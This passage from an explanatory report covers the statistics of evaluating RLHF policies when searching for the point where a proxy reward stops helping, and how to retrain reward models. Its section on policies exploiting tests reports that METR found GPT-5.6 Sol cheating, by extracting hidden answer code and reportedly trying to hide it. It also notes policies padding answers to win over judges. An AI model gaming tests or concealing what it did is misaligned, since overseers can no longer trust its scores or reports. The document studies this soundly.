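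The method also loses most of the compute savings of a single run. Training eight policies for 128,000 steps each would take 1,024,000 steps, four times as many as NM-PPO. With enough GPUs, all eight would finish in about the time of one ordinary run, but each experiment by Xu and colleagues still had a budget of at least 2,112 GPU-hours.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tunes the settings beforehand on a smaller model. Each trial can then be a separate run, unaffected by earlier trials, and this takes less compute than repeating runs of the large model. For a threshold search, this would work only if the edge is in a similar place for both models. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes, which peaked at almost the same KL divergence but not necessarily at the same proxy reward. It is therefore safer to use a small model's threshold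 to start the search than to accept it as the result.

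## How accurate, costly and reusable the evaluations are

The fourth premise is that evaluation scores are accurate enough to rank nearby thresholds. Even if policies did not drift between trials, their scores would contain chance errors, and a few hundred judgements per evaluation rarely make those errors small enough for this ranking. No number of judgements can correct a judge that rewards the wrong thing.

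### How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose a policy answers n prompts and a judge passes or fails each answer. If the pass rate is p, its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √[p(1 − p)/n]. With 500 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, that is 2.2 percentage points. If a second policy also scores near 50% on 500 different prompts, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.5/500), or 3.2 points, because both scores contain chance error.

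A true difference of 2 points is then only 0.63 standard errors, so the worse policy scores higher about 26% of the time. To cut this to 5%, the true difference must equal 1.645 standard errors, which takes

n = 0.5 × (1.645/0.02)² ≈ 3,400

prompts per policy. The risk also builds up over a search. If each of five comparisons had a 26% chance of error, all five would be right only about 22% of the time. With a 5% chance of error, it would be 77%.

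Giving both policies the same prompts helps, because a batch with many hard prompts then lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between policies A and B as

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)]/n

When the policies agree more about which prompts are hard, the covariance between their scores is larger and the error in the estimated difference is smaller. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on shared questions and found that the variance of the difference is usually about p(1 − p)/n. Near 50%, that is half of what it would be with separate prompts. With 500 shared prompts, the chance of misranking a 2-point difference falls to about 19%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 1,700 prompts.

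Policies from the same training run probably agree more than most pairs of models do. Much of the remaining error then comes from chance in the answers, because a policy can pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Wang's example, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 programming problems. An analysis that treated the problems as separate samples showed no clear difference between the runs. Comparing them problem by problem gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

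A threshold search could average checkpoints in the same way while it holds the policy at a threshold, provided the policy changes little between them. But averaging five checkpoints takes five times as many judgements. For a fixed number of judgements, a new prompt is at least as useful as another answer to an old one, because it also reduces the error from the choice of prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt makes sense when good prompts are scarce. In an example by Miller, where the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance of a policy's score by a third, and further answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

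The usual formulas understate the standard error when prompts are related. Questions about the same passage tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Offsetting an error three times as large takes about nine times as many prompts. Snippets from the same conversation could cause this problem in a dialogue task.

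The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A developer who plans around these standard errors will use between a sixth and a third of the prompts needed.

### Why a flat peak is costly to locate

Near a smooth peak, the loss in score grows with the square of the distance from the peak. Halving that distance cuts the loss to a quarter, so detecting it takes about 16 times as many prompts.

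This example treats the one-reward curve used earlier, 0.70 − 20(x − 0.48)², as a pass rate. The table gives the number of shared prompts needed to rank each threshold below the peak with a 5% error rate, using Wang's typical variance.

| Threshold | Distance from peak | Loss in pass rate | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.04 | 3.2 points | 550 |
| 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.8 points | 8,900 |
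| 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.2 points | 142,000 |

Comparing thresholds on opposite sides of the peak takes far fewer prompts. To find out whether the peak is above or below 0.47, a developer could test 0.43 and 0.51, which are equally far from it. Their pass rates are 65.0% and 68.2%, and about 600 shared prompts are enough to tell which is higher. If the curve is symmetric, the higher score at 0.51 means the peak is above 0.47. The difference between the two scores is proportional to the distance from their midpoint to the peak, so halving that distance requires four times as many prompts, rather than 16 times as many. However, a lopsided curve gives a wrong answer, and the policy has to go past the peak, from which it may not recover.

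A developer who only wants a good policy has little reason to locate the threshold this precisely, because stopping at 0.47 loses just 0.2 points. The exact location matters more if the developer wants to reuse it in another run or compare reward models.

### The winning score is too high

As noted for NM-PPO, when eight policies are equally good, the highest of their scores is too high by about 1.4 standard errors on average, by chance. That is 3.2 percentage points with 500 separate prompts per setting and a pass rate near 50%. Using the same prompts for every setting reduces the exaggeration, because an easy batch then raises every score equally. If half of the error variance is common to all the settings, the exaggeration falls to about 2.3 points.

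The best score in a search tends to be too high, because chance errors help decide which policy wins. A developer can avoid this bias by setting aside fresh prompts and scoring the chosen policy on them once, after the search. This score still has a chance error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The developer should score any baseline on the same fresh prompts. Otherwise, they might compare the best of eight scores from a threshold search with a single score from ordinary PPO, which would favour the search even if the policies were equally good.

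### Using the same test set repeatedly

The bias can become much larger when each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new data. They then kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, because they had also used that set to choose the attributes.

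Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits how much each test reveals. If a result on the test set is close to the result on the training set, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the test-set result with noise added.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. After k submissions tested on n examples, the error in the best score is at most of order (log k/n)^(1/3), whatever the entrant does. If the organiser announces every score, an entrant can inflate the result by order √(k/n) by submitting sets of random answers, keeping those that score above 50%, and then submitting their majority vote.

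Ordinary use can be much less harmful than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting to the test set.

A threshold search also has few opportunities to overfit. Golden-section search with six evaluations makes five comparisons, and across all their possible outcomes it could test at most 32 policies. By a standard bound, the highest of 32 scores is at most 2.6 standard errors too high on average, however the search chooses among them. This assumes that the scores affect training only through those comparisons. Using one set of prompts for years, to choose reward models and training settings as well as thresholds, would be closer to the experiment of Dwork and colleagues.

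### The evaluation score is itself a proxy

A fresh test set corrects for luck but not for a biased judge. A judge that scores too high by the same amount at every threshold leaves the measured peak in place, but if the error grows as the threshold rises, the measured peak moves to a higher threshold than the true peak.

Suppose the true objective at threshold x is 0.70 − 20(x − 0.48)² and the judge adds undeserved credit at a rate of b per unit of threshold. The measured peak is then at a threshold b/40 too high. If each 0.05 increase in the threshold adds 2 undeserved points, b is 0.4, the peak moves from 0.48 to 0.49, and true quality falls by 0.2 points. If each increase adds 10 undeserved points, the peak moves to 0.53 and true quality falls by 5 points. The same bias would move the peak further if the true curve were flatter.

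This is most likely when the judge and the proxy reward share a flaw. If both favour long answers, the evaluation score can keep rising while the policy pads its answers, and the search will wrongly count this as progress.

### People, model judges and larger reward models

Human judgement is usually the closest available measure of the true objective, but it is slow. If each judgement takes two minutes, judging 1,700 prompts in each of eight evaluations takes about 450 hours.

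People also disagree about whether an answer passes. If random mistakes reverse a quarter of pass-or-fail judgements, a true difference of 2 points looks like 1 point, so a comparison on separate prompts needs four times as many judgements as it would without mistakes. Taking the majority verdict of three people reduces the error rate to 16%, but raises the total to 6.3 times the number needed without mistakes. When prompts are plentiful, it is better to get one judgement on each of many answers than three on each of fewer.

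A model judge is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. It is much faster than a person but is known to prefer long answers. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compared two training methods on a model with 1 billion parameters, using a judge to measure how often each trained model beat a reference model. The paper's own method won 11.0% of comparisons, and COPO, an earlier method, won 11.9% with answers that were 9% longer. Correcting for length reversed the order, putting the paper's method ahead by 11.7% to 11.1%. The standard errors were about half a point, so neither ranking is secure.

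Evaluations with different judges can give conflicting results about whether training helped. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) reports results for a model with 3 billion parameters after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge, rose from 15.8% to 26.4%, or to 21.4% after correction for length. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers, fell slightly from 6.4 to 6.3. A search guided by AlpacaEval would therefore have continued, even though MT-Bench showed no improvement.

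Developers can measure a judge's random error by repeating its judgements. *Elo-Evolve*, a 2026 paper, argues that choosing between two answers is less noisy than scoring each one, and tested this by having a judge with 14 billion parameters make every judgement five times. But repetition can't reveal a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer, because the judge will give the same verdict each time.

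A larger reward model is even faster and always gives the same answer the same score. Singhal and colleagues used one in place of human labellers and acknowledge that it lacks the randomness of human feedback. The larger model may also share flaws with a smaller proxy trained on similar comparisons. Experiments that define the larger model's score as the true objective cannot detect these shared flaws.

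| Evaluator | Cost | Random error | Bias that could move the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Highest, in time and pay | Disagreement between people | May favour confident or agreeable answers |
| Model judge | One or more model calls per answer | Variation between repeated judgements | Often favours longer answers |
| Larger reward model | One scoring pass per answer | None for a given answer | May share flaws with the proxy |

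A compromise is to let a model judge score every answer and use human judgements on a sample to correct its scores. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, it passes 55%, and a developer who knows both rates can calculate the true 50%. But the rates may change during training. At a higher threshold, only 48% of answers might be good while the judge passes 30% of the bad ones, because the policy has learned to make them look convincing. The judge then passes 58.8%, and correcting this with the old rates gives about 55%, so the worse policy appears better. The developer therefore needs human judgements at several thresholds, particularly the highest.

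### When the policy exploits the test

A policy can also exploit the evaluation directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half of the time.

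METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide what it had done.

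METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

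Running more tasks of the same kind would not settle which figure to use. The same problem could change the direction of a threshold search. Suppose a policy solves 50% of tasks honestly and cheats on another 2% at threshold A, but solves 46% honestly and cheats on another 10% at threshold B.

| Treatment of cheating | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 52% | 56% |
| Count as failure | 50% | 46% |
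| Leave out | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The search selects B under the first rule and A under the second, and the two are nearly tied under the third. A developer should choose the rule before the search starts and inspect some of the successful answers at each threshold. If the true objective is honest work, cheating must count as failure, but undetected cheating will still raise the score.

### Spending the judgements on a better reward model

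A threshold search looks for the best point on the existing curve. Developers could instead use the same judgements to retrain the reward model, which would change the curve and the point where the proxy reward stops helping.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels.

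Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

The three rounds after the first used about 3,000 new comparisons, roughly as many judgements as six evaluations with 500 prompts each. But the rounds required more training, because the most reliable approach was to restart each one from the original model, so four rounds meant four policy runs. Continuing from the previous policy would have taken less training, but overoptimized policies were hard to recover. A developer would also have to find a new threshold for each new reward model.

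R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model during a single run without new labels. It feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, then trains a small part of the reward model to rank the answer it already scores highest above the one it scores lowest. On held-out comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another.

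R2M therefore uses none of the judgements that a threshold search needs. But without new labels, it provides no direct way to detect when the answer it scores highest exploits a flaw, and training on that answer could strengthen the mistake. The held-out comparisons do not rule this out, because they may not include the exploits that the policy has learned. R2M would also be awkward to combine with a threshold search. It tends to give higher rewards than the original reward model, so a fixed threshold would mean something different as training continued.

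AERO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, uses new labels but is designed to need fewer of them. Several reward models each pick the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If they disagree strongly, a labeller compares two of the answers. If they mostly agree, AERO uses their preference as the label. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, AERO reached a length-corrected win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 labels. SEA, the closest earlier method, reached 14.2% with 45,300, and a simpler method that labels every prompt reached 12.9% with 64,000.

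In a control experiment, AERO did better than a version that chose prompts for labelling at random, so its method of selecting prompts helped. But these totals are far larger than the 4,000 judgements in eight evaluations of 500 prompts, and the labeller was a reward model whose judgements never contradicted each other. Fresh labels also did not always prevent a decline. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the simpler method's win rate fell from 10.2% to 8.8% between 38,400 and 64,000 labels, although this was a single run.

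None of these experiments compares retraining the reward model with searching for the threshold using the same number of judgements. The flat peak still suggests doing a rough search first and then retraining. Once the search is close to the threshold, further evaluations can add very little, whereas a better reward model could raise the peak.

The final test needs prompts that weren't used to train the reward model, and preferably a different judge. If one judge both labels the training data and scores the final policy, training will push the policy towards that judge's biases, and those biases will raise the final score as if they were improvements.
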